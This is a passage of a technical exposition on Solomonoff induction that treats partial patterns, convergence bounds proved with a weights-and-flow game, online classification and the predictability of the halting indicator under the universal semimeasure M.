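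The result is an assignment of weights to finite strings that a program can approximate from below and whose sum is at most 1. The values 2^(−K(y)) dominate every such assignment, just as M dominates lower semicomputable semimeasures. Let x be a string that obeys the rule and ends just before an even position. All of M's weight on x1 comes from programs that break the rule at that point, so there is a constant c, the same for all x, with

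M(x1) ≤ c · 2^(−K(x1)).

From here it is a short step to the prediction. A program for x1 becomes a program for x0 if a fixed instruction flips its last bit, so K(x1) and K(x0) differ by at most a constant. With a new constant c′,

M_norm(1 | x) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)) ≤ c′ · 2^(−K(x0)) / M(x0).

The right-hand side compares two ways of giving weight to the same string x0, which obeys the rule. The numerator counts programs that write x0 and halt, and the denominator counts all programs whose output begins with x0. If this ratio tends to zero along the sequence, so does the probability of the wrong bit. (The last line of the published proof has this probability tending to 1, which is a slip for 0.)

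When the odd bits are coin flips, both kinds of program have to store n of them after n pairs, but a program that halts must also specify where to stop, which takes about K(n) more bits. The stored bits cancel, so the ratio shrinks to the order of 2^(−K(n)). For a typical n near a million, the code used earlier takes 31 bits, which makes the ratio about one in two billion, up to a constant factor. The argument from shorter programs was therefore nearly right, but it should have compared programs that continue the pattern with programs that store the same odd bits plus the place where they break it.

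The mixture with H shows why this proof uses computability. H has no program, so no machine can check H's output for the first violation and turn it into a program that halts.

The rule has to be total for a similar reason. The new machine checks the rule on every string that any program writes, and if the rule's program ran for ever on one of these strings, the check would never finish. Lattimore and colleagues relax this condition by running the checks in parallel, so that the rule has to give an answer only along the actual sequence. They suspect that the theorem fails for rules that can run for ever instead of giving a prediction. They also leave open what happens if the pattern is itself random, as when a biased coin decides the even bits.

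### The unpublished step

The proof is elementary except for the claim that 2^(−K(x)) / M(x) tends to zero along every infinite sequence. Lattimore and colleagues support this claim by citing an unpublished 2010 note by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky, which they knew from private communication.

The claim is plausible for sequences at both extremes. Along the all-zero sequence, M stays above a positive value while 2^(−K(x)) shrinks. For a Martin-Löf random sequence, the ratios of 2^(−K(x)) to 2^(−n), where n is the length of x, have a finite sum over all n by a known theorem. M(x) is at least a fixed fraction of 2^(−n), so the ratio of 2^(−K(x)) to M(x) must tend to zero too. The difficult cases are the sequences in between, which are uncomputable but have some structure.

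The claim also concerns one infinite sequence at a time. The ratio does not tend to zero for the strings 1, 01, 001, 0001 and so on, but they are not a counterexample because they are not prefixes of a single infinite sequence. Each string breaks the all-zero pattern at its last bit, and as the proof above shows, M's weight on such a string comes from programs that could just as well halt there.

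Andreev and Kumok (2014) obtained a copy of the note from Miller and stated its result in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*. Their theorem limits how far that result can be strengthened, because along some sequences the ratios tend to zero so slowly that their sum is infinite. This can happen even when a program can list the positions of all the ones, as it can for the halting indicator.

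For years, the main positive result about partial patterns rested on a proof that was not public. Bauwens and Kuznetsov looked for a public version, found none, and proved the convergence in a different way, using a game between two players. Their proof also shows how fast the errors shrink. Now that there are two separate proofs, there is little reason to doubt the result.

### Probability lost to programs that stop

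The theorem so far concerns M_norm. Plain M gives the wrong bit probability M(x1)/M(x). Since M(x) is at least M(x0) + M(x1), this probability is no higher than M_norm's, so it also tends to zero. But the remaining probability need not all go to the correct bit. Some of it belongs to programs that write x and then nothing more, and Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of repeated bits on which this share does not tend to zero.

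They begin with a single string z on which almost all of M's weight belongs to programs that stop. To build it, they fix a number n, start with the empty string, and approximate M from below. Whenever the approximate value of either one-bit extension of z rises above 2^(−n), they append the other bit to z and continue with the longer string. Each step excludes a branch with more than 2^(−n) of the weight, and the total weight is at most 1, so there are fewer than 2^n steps. When z has stopped growing, M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most 2^(−n).

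The value of z itself is much larger. A program that contains n can carry out the whole procedure and write each bit of z as soon as it is settled. M(z) is therefore at least 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, and

M(0 | z) + M(1 | z) ≤ constant · 2^(1 − n + K(n)).

For n = 30, the earlier code takes 12 bits for a number of this size, so the power of two is 2^(−17), or about one in 130,000. As n grows, this power soon becomes small enough to outweigh any constant. The program that writes z is itself one of those that stop writing bits. After the last bit, it keeps running the approximation and waits for a value to pass the threshold. No value ever does, but nothing about the program shows this.

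One such string affects only one prediction, so Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many of them end to end. Earlier strings can change the prediction after a later one by at most a factor that depends on the earlier strings' complexity, so choosing each new n large enough overcomes this factor. In the resulting sequence, the sum of M's probabilities for 0 and 1 repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero.

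Finally, they write every bit twice, so that 011 becomes 001111. A program that stopped after the third bit of the old sequence corresponds to one that stops halfway through the third pair of the new one, after 00111. Translating it adds a fixed number of bits to its length. So at infinitely many even positions, at least a fixed share of M's weight belongs to programs that have stopped, and M's probability for the repeated bit does not tend to 1. If each added bit is a 0 instead of a copy, the same steps give a sequence with a 0 at every even position, and plain M fails on it in the same way.

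How serious the failure is depends on how M is used. The lost share that the proof guarantees could be tiny, because translating between sequences introduces constants that might be as small as a millionth. M's probability for the correct repeated bit also stays above some fixed positive value, as Lattimore and colleagues note, while its probability for the wrong bit tends to zero. So anyone who guesses the more probable bit will make only finitely many mistakes at the even positions, with or without normalisation. But plain M's probability for the correct bit may still not converge to 1.

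This problem does not arise on computable sequences, because the bound of k ln 2 on the total error applies to plain M, so the share of programs that stop has to shrink. Lattimore and colleagues were surprised that normalisation mattered, since they knew of no other result about prediction that depended on it. Leike and Hutter give a later example in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, using the hypothesis that all ravens are black and a computable sequence of observations that fits it. Belief in the hypothesis falls infinitely often along the sequence with plain M, but only finitely often with M_norm.

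### Which version of M fails

The counterexample uses the prior obtained by feeding coin flips into a universal monotone machine. Many authors define M more broadly, as any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. Two such priors agree on every string up to a constant factor, but their predictions can differ. Suppose one prior gives x the value 0.2 and x0 the value 0.1, while another gives both strings 0.1. These values differ by at most a factor of two, but the probability of a 0 after x is 1/2 under the first prior and 1 under the second.

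Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that Lattimore and colleagues use the narrower definition. They believe, but do not prove, that under the broader one the failure on repeated bits occurs for some versions of M but not for all. Their own theorem on convergence for partial patterns holds for the normalised predictions of every version. Without normalisation, the failure to converge may therefore depend on which version is used, a choice that most theorems can ignore.

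## How fast a partial pattern is learned

The 2011 theorem about M_norm gives no rate of convergence. It guarantees that the error at the positions a pattern fixes tends to zero, but an error of 1/log₂ n at the nth such position would satisfy this and still be about 5% after a million positions. Lattimore and colleagues thought a much stronger result might hold, in which the total error at the fixed positions is at most a constant times the prefix complexity of the rule. The total error for a simple rule would then be about as small as for a simple computable sequence, where it stays below k ln 2 plus a constant.

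Bauwens and Kuznetsov show in their 2026 preprint that the total error at the fixed positions can grow without limit, even when the fixed bits are just zeros at the even positions. But it grows very slowly, and the sum of the squared errors is always finite.

### Errors and squared errors

Suppose a k-bit program decides which finite strings obey a pattern, and every prefix of an infinite sequence obeys it. The pattern fixes a bit if the opposite bit would break the pattern. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the squares of M_norm's errors at the fixed positions add up to at most a constant times k⁴ · 2^(2k). Because this sum is finite, the errors at those positions tend to zero, which proves convergence without the unpublished step.

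For k = 20, the bound is about 1.8 × 10^17 even before the constant, while k ln 2 is about 14. If the squared errors add up to S, an error of 0.1 or more can occur up to 100·S times, so the bound gives no useful limit on the number of bad predictions. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a bound polynomial in k is possible.

For the plain sum of errors over the first N bits, they prove an upper limit of a constant times k² · 2^k · (log N)² · (log log N)², with logarithms to base 2. They also prove a lower limit for zeros at the even positions. For infinitely many finite strings that obey this pattern, the total error is at least a constant times

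log N / (log log N)²,

where N is the string's length. Leaving out the constant, this is about 1 for a million bits and reaches 10 only at around 2^1024 bits. No computer will ever read a sequence long enough for this growth to matter, but it rules out any fixed limit like k ln 2.

The lower limit concerns finite strings, which need not be prefixes of one infinite sequence. A short argument shows that the total error can also be infinite along a single sequence. Let x be the odd bits seen so far, and let y be the same bits with a 0 between each pair of neighbours, so that x = 101 gives y = 10001. The next bit after y should be 0. A program that writes x and halts can be turned into one that writes y and then a 1, so M(y1) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(x)). In the other direction, leaving out the zeros turns any program for y into a program for x, so M(y) is at most a constant times M(x).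 Dividing gives

M_norm(1 | y) ≥ constant · 2^(−K(x)) / M(x).

The 2011 proof gives the same ratio, with a different constant, as an upper bound. The error at an even position is therefore 2^(−K(x)) / M(x), up to a constant factor. These ratios have an infinite sum on Andreev and Kumok's sequence. If the odd bits come from that sequence, the total error at the even positions is also infinite, although their theorem doesn't give the rate at which it grows.

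### A game of weights and flow

Both sides of this ratio can be approximated only from below. Andreev and Kumok turned the comparison into a game, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov use the same game to prove their bounds.

Two players, Alice and Bob, take turns on the infinite binary tree, whose nodes are the finite strings. Alice puts weights on nodes. She may raise a weight but never lower it, and her weights may total at most 1. Bob sends at most one unit of flow into the tree from the root, and the two children of a node together receive no more than the node itself. He may increase the flow through a node but never reduce it. The ratio at a node is Alice's weight there divided by Bob's flow through it. Alice wants a branch along which the ratios have a large sum, and Bob wants to keep the sum small on every branch. The bound on squared errors uses the sum of the squared ratios instead.

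Alice's weight at a node represents M's weight on the programs that break the pattern there, and Bob's flow is a semimeasure. Suppose Bob has a computable strategy that always succeeds, and Alice's moves copy the successive approximations of M. Bob's replies then define a lower semicomputable semimeasure, which M dominates. Therefore, M_norm's error at each fixed position is at most Bob's ratio times the dominance factor.

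The factor 2^k in the bounds comes from this last step. Bob has to know the pattern to play, so describing his semimeasure takes about k + 2 log k bits, and the dominance factor is about k² · 2^k. The game itself has the same limit for every pattern.

### Bob's rule

Bauwens and Kuznetsov begin with a simpler game that has a parameter C. A chain is a set of C nodes, each below the previous one on the same branch. Bob has to prevent any chain in which every ratio exceeds 1/C.

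He waits until such a chain appears, then sends just enough extra flow from the root to the chain's last node to bring one of the C ratios down to 1/C. He repeats this until no such chain is left.

Bob's strategy works as long as he doesn't run out of flow. A node's shortfall is the flow it still needs to bring its ratio down to 1/C. For a node with weight w and flow B, this is C·w − B, or zero if that is negative. Alice's weights add up to at most 1, so all the shortfalls she ever creates add up to at most C. When Bob sends an extra amount δ, it passes through all C nodes of the chain, each with a shortfall of at least δ, so the total shortfall drops by at least C·δ. His extra amounts therefore add up to at most C/C = 1, which is the flow he has.

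For example, let C = 2, and suppose Alice puts 1/4 on node 0 and 1/4 on node 00. Each node then has a shortfall of 1/2. Bob sends half a unit of flow through 0 to 00, which removes both shortfalls. If Alice then does the same at nodes 1 and 11, Bob sends his other half unit through 1 to 11. Alice has now used all her weight and Bob all his flow, and no ratio exceeds 1/2. One unit of flow is enough because the same flow counts at every node it passes through.

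To control the whole sum, Bob applies the rule for the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all at once. For the threshold 2^(−i), he waits for a chain of i(i+1)·2^i nodes, which is longer than the simple rule requires. By the same accounting, this threshold uses at most 1/(i(i+1)) of his flow, and these shares (1/2, 1/6, 1/12, …) add up to 1. The table shows the resulting limits on any one branch.

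| Ratio at the node | Number of nodes, fewer than | Most they add to the sum of squares | Most they add to the plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 96 | 6 | 24 |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 320 | 5 | 40 |

The entries for the squares soon shrink and add up to 32 over all thresholds. The entries for the plain sum keep growing, so this strategy gives no finite limit for that sum.

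At most three nodes on a branch can have a ratio above 1, but these ratios could be huge. Bob therefore uses half his flow to follow Alice's weights directly, which keeps every ratio at or below 2 and at most doubles the ratios that were not above 1. By Bauwens and Kuznetsov's formula, the sum of squares is then at most 268. For the plain sum on a tree of depth N, only about log N thresholds matter, and dividing the flow differently among them gives the limit of order (log N)².

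### Alice's threat

If Alice had to place all her weights before Bob moved, he could keep the plain sum at or below 1 on every branch by splitting the flow at each node between the two children in proportion to the total weight in the subtree under each. Andreev and Kumok use this to show that the ratios have a bounded sum if M is replaced by a version that can consult the halting indicator. The slow learning therefore comes from having to commit probability before it is known what the competing programs will do.

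Alice does better by holding weight back. In Andreev and Kumok's smallest example, she puts 1/4 on node 0 and 1/4 on node 00, and keeps 1/2 in reserve. Bob has three possible replies:

- He sends less than 1/2 to node 0. Both ratios are then above 1/2, so their sum is above 1.
- He sends more than 1/2 to node 0. Less than 1/2 is left for node 1, so Alice puts her reserve there and gets a ratio above 1.
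- He sends exactly 1/2 to node 0. To keep the sum at 1, he has to pass all of it on to 00. Alice puts her reserve on 01, which can now never receive more than 1/2. The ratio there is at least 1, and node 0 adds at least 1/4.

Bob cannot safely send much flow to node 0, because Alice might still use node 1. Her full strategy repeats this idea, replacing single weights with whole copies of a weaker strategy. Each repetition adds less to the sum than the last and requires a deeper tree. Once the sum has reached s, the next gain is only about 2^(−4s). In Bauwens and Kuznetsov's calculation, the required depth grows exponentially with s, so Alice can reach a sum of order log N on a tree of depth N.

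Her strategy depends on N, so turning it into a result about M_norm introduces a factor of 2^(K(N)). Bauwens and Kuznetsov keep this factor small by choosing depths of the form N = 2^(2^ℓ). A program can then compute N from ℓ = log log N, which can be specified in about 2 log ℓ bits. This produces the (log log N)² in the denominator.

### Online classification

Online classification, such as labelling images of handwritten characters one after another, can be treated as sequence prediction by alternating inputs and labels in one sequence and encoding each input so that its end is recognisable. The classifier, a program that computes each label from its input, is then a partial pattern because it determines every label but does not constrain the inputs.

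Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films by their video files. The rule should be fairly easy to learn. Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies if a computable distribution produces the films, but the bound depends on the complexity of that distribution as well as the rule's. A realistic distribution over films might take an enormous number of bits to describe, and it isn't clear what "realistic" would mean.

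The proven bound for classifiers is much better than the one for patterns in general. If a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed computable time limit, the squared errors add up to at most a constant times k³ · (log k)⁴, whatever the inputs are. Doubling k from 20 to 40 multiplies this expression by about 18, while it multiplies the expression for general patterns by about 18 trillion. The time limit affects the constant, which could be large.

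The improvement comes from letting Bob play against all classifiers of length k at once. He then needs to know only k, not the particular classifier, so describing his strategy takes about 2 log k bits instead of k. But if he simply divided his flow among the 2^k classifiers, he would lose the factor of 2^k again. Bauwens and Kuznetsov avoid this loss with an idea from the halving algorithm, which predicts by majority vote.

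At each label, the classifiers that agree with all the labels so far vote on the next one. The part of the tree where the label follows the majority stays in the current group, and the part where it follows the minority goes into the next group. A data sequence therefore moves to a later group only when the majority is wrong, which rules out at least half of the voting classifiers. With fewer than 2^k classifiers, k groups are enough. For k = 20, Bob plays 20 copies of the game instead of about a million.

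The vote works because all classifiers make predictions at the same positions. Two general patterns might fix bits at different positions, so there would be no common vote. Bob needs the time limit because he has to list the classifiers, and no program can tell which short programs always give an answer. With a time limit, he can run each program for the allowed time and use a default label if it hasn't finished.

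The plain sum of errors can still grow without limit. The lower bound of order log N / (log log N)², where N is now the number of labels, holds even for a classifier that gives every input the label 0.

### Leaving the inputs unpredicted

M assigns probabilities to both the inputs and the labels, although only the labels matter here. A program can therefore make up for predicting the labels badly by predicting the inputs well. In the previous section's mixture of *even zeros* and *odd zeros*, this kept the error at the even positions at 1/3 forever.

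An online semimeasure, which Alexey Chernov and colleagues defined in 2008, avoids this. It assigns a value to each list of inputs and labels. Adding an input leaves the value unchanged, and the values after adding each of the two possible labels sum to at most the value before. The inputs are therefore taken as given, and no hypothesis gains or loses weight because of them.

Suppose we treat the odd bits of the all-zero sequence as inputs and the even bits as labels. *Even zeros* predicts every label correctly and keeps its weight of 1/2. *Odd zeros* gives each label a probability of 1/2, so its weight halves each time. The mixture now gives the correct labels probabilities of 3/4, 5/6, 9/10, 17/18, and so on. The errors over the whole sequence add up to about 0.63, below the limit of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for a hypothesis that starts with half the weight.

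One lower semicomputable online semimeasure, M_on, dominates all the others. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that if the classifier has prefix complexity k, M_on's total error on the labels is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, even without normalisation. The proof is the same as for computable sequences. Under M_on the probability of the next input is always 1, so the losses on the labels alone add up to −log₂ of the value of the whole list. This value is at least a constant times 2^(−k), because the programs that agree with all the labels include the true classifier. With M, the label losses do not add up this way, because the probability of the next input comes between one label and the next.

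M_on requires the input bits to be specified in advance, whereas M_norm learns a partial pattern wherever it occurs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov mention one established use of M_on, in Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement learning agent that models its environment with such a semimeasure.

The post *Subsequence Induction (draft)* proposes a more flexible version for predictors with limited running time, in which each hypothesis may predict only some of the bits. Where a hypothesis makes no prediction, the algorithm assigns it the algorithm's own probability, so its weight does not change. A hypothesis that predicts only that the bits at even positions are zero, and is never wrong, would never lose weight, and the algorithm's total loss at those positions could not exceed −log₂ of that hypothesis's initial weight. The post gives no proof for its algorithm, and the method applies only in a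 narrow setting. It does not carry over directly to M, because a copy of M's own predictions need not be lower semicomputable.

### Coin flips beside an adversary's bits

Lattimore and colleagues left open the case of random patterns, which fix the probability of a bit rather than the bit itself. In *Two questions about Solomonoff induction*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant considered a sequence whose odd bits come from fair coin flips. An adversary chooses each even bit, possibly in an uncomputable way, after seeing all the earlier bits but none of the later flips. Garrabrant asked whether the predicted probability of a 1 at the odd positions converges to one half.

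His other question is about a coin that lands on 1 with an uncomputable probability r, with no adversary involved. Laplace's rule nearly settles it, as one reply suggested, because the rule converges to r and M dominates it. After n flips, the rule's expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows r by about ½ log₂ n bits, and M's excess is at most a constant more. M_norm's predictions must therefore be close to r at almost all positions, but an excess that keeps growing does not rule out rare exceptions that continue forever.

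When an adversary chooses every other bit, M's predictions for the coin flips may not be close to 1/2 even at most positions. Suppose hypothesis A treats every bit as a fair coin flip, while B predicts all the adversary's bits correctly but gives the coin a probability of 3/4 for a 1. A loses 2 bits per pair, while B loses about 1.21 on average, all on the coin flips. A mixture of the two therefore shifts its weight to B, and its probability for a 1 on the coin flips converges to 3/4. If B is a computable measure, M also contains a corrected copy of B with the coin's probability set to 1/2, which loses about 0.21 fewer bits per pair than B. But a lower semicomputable semimeasure does not always split into separate predictors for the odd and even bits, so this correction is not available for every hypothesis in M.

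The analysis is easy when the adversary always picks the bit to which M_norm gives the lower probability. M_norm then loses at least one bit on each of the adversary's bits, or at least n bits over n pairs. By dominance over A, M_norm's total loss is at most 2n bits plus a constant, so it loses at most n bits plus a constant on the coin flips. Every predictor loses at least n bits on average on n flips, so M_norm's expected excess loss on the flips is bounded for the whole sequence, and its predictions for them almost surely converge to one half. Ebtekar (2022) uses the same reasoning for an adversary that chooses every bit, in the mailing-list discussion *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*. Adversaries are harder to analyze when M_norm can partly predict their bits, because low loss on those bits can offset extra loss on the coin flips.

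The general question still appears to be open. Another person who replied to Garrabrant pointed to the 2011 theorem but found no proof for either of his questions, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bounds cover only patterns that fully determine certain bits. Hutter and Muchnik show in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* that some universal semimeasures fail on some random sequences even when the whole source is computable, so even a positive answer could probably hold only with probability one.

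## The halting indicator: uncomputable, yet predicted with few errors

The nth bit of the halting indicator is fixed by whether the nth program halts, but no program can compute the whole sequence. M still predicts it well. Its cumulative loss on the first million bits is at most about 20 bits, plus smaller terms and a constant that depends on the universal machine.

The sequence depends on how we number the programs. We usually list them by length, and alphabetically within each length. Another numbering could put an obviously halting program at every odd position, which would make half the bits trivial to predict. The upper bounds on the loss hold for any computable numbering, but the true loss can be much smaller than the bounds if programs whose halting is hard to determine appear only rarely in the list.

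### A time limit and a list of exceptions

A simple program gets most of the bits right. It runs the nth program for 10^10 steps and writes 1 if that program halts within this time and 0 otherwise. It is wrong only about programs that halt later, and a stored list of those programs' numbers corrects these mistakes.

Suppose that 10 of the first 2^20 (1,048,576) programs are late halters. Naming each one takes 20 bits, so a list of them takes 200 bits, or about 178 if their order is ignored. Both figures are far smaller than the million or so bits needed to store the sequence itself, but the list has to grow with the sequence. If late halters are just as common among the first 2^30 programs, there are 10,240 of them, and even the unordered list takes about 185,500 bits. The loss would then grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, as it does for a rule with patternless exceptions.

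The late halters do have some pattern, though. A program can find every one of them by waiting long enough, but it can't compute when to stop waiting.

### One number instead of the list

The missing information is the number of programs that halt. If we know that exactly k of the first N programs halt, we can run all N in parallel until k have halted. The others will never halt, so we can write down all N bits.

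For example, take 16 toy programs with invented running times. Nine of them halt:

| Steps run | Program that halts | Number halted so far | Indicator if we stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0001 0000 0000 0000 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 0001 0000 0010 0000 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1001 0000 0010 0000 |
| 5 | 14 | 4 | 1001 0000 0010 0100 |
| 7 | 8 | 5 | 1001 0001 0010 0100 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 1011 0001 0010 0100 |
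| 40 | 6 | 7 | 1011 0101 0010 0100 |
| 900 | 9 | 8 | 1011 0101 1010 0100 |
| 65,000 | 13 | 9 | 1011 0101 1010 1100 |

Programs 2, 5, 7, 10, 12, 15 and 16 run forever. With a time limit of 100 steps, we would miss programs 9 and 13, which halt later, and naming both would take 8 bits. The number of programs that halt is between 0 and 16, so it fits in 5 bits. This saves only 3 bits here, but for 2^20 programs the count takes 21 bits, compared with 178 for the list of missed programs. For 2^30 programs, the count takes 31 bits, compared with about 185,500 for the list.

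A program with the count 8 stops after 900 steps and wrongly writes a 0 for program 13. A program with the count 10 waits for a tenth program to halt and never writes anything. Nobody has a general method for finding the right count, but M works without one because its sum includes a program for every possible count.

To see what this does to the predictions, give equal weight to the 17 programs with counts from 0 to 16. The seven programs whose counts are too high write nothing. The other ten write the nine strings in the table and, for the count 0, a string of zeros. If we ignore the programs that write nothing, the probability of the next bit is the share of the remaining programs that write it. All the remaining programs agree on the next bit except at five positions:

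| Position | Steps until that program halts | Programs still matching the data | Those that write the correct 1 | Probability of the correct bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 40 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 900 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 13 | 65,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

The loss over all 16 bits is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. It rises to log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, if we include the weight of the programs that write nothing. Assigning probability 1/2 to each bit would give a loss of 16 bits.

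Prediction is uncertain only at the positions of programs that halt after running longer than every earlier halting program in the list. The 1 at position 9 rules out every predictor that waits fewer than 900 steps. The remaining predictors wait long enough for programs 11 and 14 to halt, after 2 and 5 steps, so they predict both bits correctly. The zeros cause no loss because none of these predictors ever outputs a 1 for a program that runs forever. M itself never predicts a bit with complete certainty, even in a computable sequence.

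### M's loss on the first n bits

To turn this into a limit on M's loss, we round n up to the next power of two, N = 2^j. A program for the first N bits needs the fixed instructions for running programs and counting, the exponent j, and the count. If N is 2^20, the count takes 21 bits and the exponent takes 12 in the code used earlier. If the instructions take c bits, M's cumulative loss on the first 1,048,576 bits is at most 33 + c bits.

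For general n, the count takes fewer than log₂ n + 2 bits, and the exponent takes at most about 2 log₂ log₂ n. With a slightly larger constant c,

−log₂ M(x₁…xₙ) ≤ log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c.

Doubling the length of the sequence adds a little over one bit to this limit. For a sequence of 2^40 bits, about a trillion, the same code gives a limit of 54 + c.

A predictor that always guesses the more probable bit is therefore wrong at most 33 + c times in the first million positions. The constant c could easily exceed 33 bits, because the instructions have to simulate arbitrary programs. If they take 200 bits, the limit is 233 wrong guesses, or about one in 4,500.

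This result follows from dominance. Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not give it, because no computable source produces the halting indicator with certainty. Sterkenburg calls this kind of guarantee optimality, in contrast to reliability, which requires a computable source. Optimality is useful here because a mixture of the counting programs predicts the sequence well, and M is guaranteed to predict nearly as well as that mixture.

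### Barzdin's bounds

The count argument works for every enumerable set of whole numbers, that is, every set whose members a program can list in some order. The indicator of such a set has a 1 at the position of each member and a 0 everywhere else. J. Barzdin (also spelled Barzdins) published the logarithmic limit in 1968, along with a matching lower limit for some enumerable sets.

Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, proves both limits for decision complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the correct bit when given any position up to n. It is at most log₂ n plus a constant, without the log log term. Gács avoids that term by padding the count with zeros until the program has the right length, so the machine can compute N from the length of its input. A monotone machine cannot detect where its input ends, so its program has to encode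 the exponent.

For the lower limit, Gács uses a sequence whose qth bit is 1 if program q outputs 0 when given its own number as input, and 0 otherwise. Suppose program p outputs the correct bit for every position up to n. If p were at most n, the program would have to output the correct bit for position p. But the correct bit there is 1 if the program outputs 0, and 0 if it outputs 1. So p must be greater than n, and a program with such a high number is at least about log₂ n bits long.

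M's loss has the same lower bound up to a constant. Suppose M's loss on some string is less than k bits, so M assigns the string a value above 2^(−k). Fewer than 2^k strings of any one length can have values this high. As we approximate M from below, the strings whose values have passed 2^(−k) form a growing tree. We number each new branch, and the branch keeps its number as it gets longer. We need fewer than 2^k numbers, so k bits are enough to identify the branch that contains the string. A program given this number can then compute any bit of the string from the bit's position. M's loss is therefore at least the decision complexity minus a constant, and on Gács's sequence it is at least log₂ n minus a constant.

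This lower limit also applies to the halting indicator if programs are numbered in order of length. To turn Gács's question about program q into a halting question, we write a program that runs q on its own number and halts only if the output is 0. The extra instructions take a fixed number of bits, so the new program's position in the list is at most a fixed multiple of q. A program that answers halting questions up to that multiple of n can therefore answer Gács's questions up to n. With such a numbering, M's loss lies between log₂ n and log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, give or take a constant.

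Some published results give 2 log₂ n instead. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) cites Martin Kummer's theorem that, for some enumerable set, the shortest program that outputs exactly the first n bits has at least 2 log₂ n bits, minus a constant, for infinitely many n. Such a program has to specify both which programs halt and where the output stops, and each can take about log₂ n bits. M(x) also counts programs whose output continues past x, so M's loss does not include the bits that specify where to stop. The short programs can also take a very long time to run, because for some enumerable sets any program that obeys a computable time limit needs a number of bits proportional to n.

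Other numberings can make the loss much smaller. Li and Vitányi (1995), in *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity*, take a halting indicator and insert 2^i zeros after its ith bit. The result is the halting indicator for a list with 2^i versions of an endless loop added after the ith program. Its first million bits contain only about 20 of the original bits. Writing down the number of halting programs among the first n then takes about log₂ log₂ n bits, and M's loss grows at about that rate. Flipping every bit, so that a 1 marks a program that never halts, changes the loss by at most a constant. No program can list the positions of the ones in the flipped sequence, and Li and Vitányi point out that a logarithmic limit is therefore not unique to enumerable sets.

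### Why the loss never stops growing

M's total loss on the halting indicator is infinite, even if the programs are numbered so that the hard halting questions are very sparse. This is because any sequence whose prefixes all have M-values above some fixed positive number is computable, and the halting indicator is not.

Suppose that M's value for longer and longer prefixes of a sequence falls towards 0.010 and never goes below it. At some length n₀ the value drops below 0.018 and stays there. Let x be any prefix at least that long. The extension of x by the correct next bit has an M-value of at least 0.010, so the wrong extension has an M-value of less than 0.008. To find the next bit, a program can approximate M(x0) and M(x1) from below until one of them passes 0.009, which only the correct extension can do. The program writes the last bit of that extension and repeats.

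This program has to store only the first n₀ bits and the number 0.009. If the limit is some other positive number L, a stored threshold between L/2 and L works the same way. We may not be able to find the right threshold or n₀, but some program contains them, so the sequence is computable.

If a program outputs a sequence, the M-values of the sequence's prefixes also stay above a positive number, as the bound of k ln 2 showed. M's total loss is therefore finite on exactly the computable sequences. The halting indicator is uncomputable, so the M-values of its prefixes tend to zero and M's total loss on it is infinite. The sum of M's errors is infinite too. If it were finite, the product of the probabilities M assigns to the correct bits would stay above zero, but this product gives the M-values of the prefixes, which tend to zero.

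Gács proves a similar result for decision complexity in a few lines. Suppose that for every n, some program of at most 50 bits gives the first n bits correctly. Only finitely many programs are this short, so one must work for infinitely many values of n, and therefore for every position. The proof is harder for ordinary complexity with n given, and Gács attributes it to Albert Meyer. The corresponding claim is false for prefix complexity. Li and Vitányi cite Robert Solovay's result that for some uncomputable sequences, describing any prefix takes at most a fixed number of bits more than describing its length.

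### A rule that predicts only the ones

M's limited loss on the halting indicator does not come from a partial pattern of the kind covered by the 2011 theorem. Lattimore and colleagues note that a program can predict the ones but not the zeros. To predict the nth bit, it runs the nth program and answers 1 if that program halts. If the nth program runs for ever, the predicting program does too, so it never answers.

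Such a rule is partially computable, meaning it computes an answer at some positions and gives none at others. We cannot make it output "no prediction" at the zeros, because it would then give one of two answers at every position, and those answers would decide which programs halt.

The proof of their theorem cuts off each program's output at its first violation of the rule. This doesn't work here because a later violation can be detected before an earlier one. Suppose a program writes 1000 on the toy list. Program 4 halts after one step, which shows that the 0 at position 4 is wrong. The 0 at position 3 is also wrong, but this becomes clear only at step 12. A machine that cuts the output off at position 4 has therefore cut it in the wrong place, and it can never rule out that an earlier violation will be detected.

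The more recent bounds by Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not apply either, because no program can decide whether a string agrees with the halting indicator. A program can eventually detect a wrong 0 but cannot confirm that a 0 is right.

### How confident single predictions become

A program with a fixed time limit and a fixed list works for only finitely many bits, as does one with a fixed count. M still assigns high probability to the correct bit at most positions, because as each program fails, longer ones with larger counts replace it. If the instructions take 200 bits, the bound on total loss keeps the sum of M's errors over the first 1,048,576 positions to at most 233 ln 2, or about 162. The average error is then at most about 0.00015, and at most about 1,620 positions can have an error of 0.1 or more. As the number of positions grows, the average error tends to zero, and so does the share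 of positions where the error exceeds any fixed size.

However, a loss of about log₂ n bits does not guarantee that the errors tend to zero. Daylight and colleagues construct sequences whose prefixes are as easy to describe as those of an enumerable set by inserting runs of 2^i zeros between the bits of a hard sequence. If the hard sequence consists of coin flips, the first n bits contain about log₂ n flips. M's loss then grows at about the same rate as on the halting indicator, and its average error tends to zero, but its error at the flips does not because its predictions there almost surely converge to one half.

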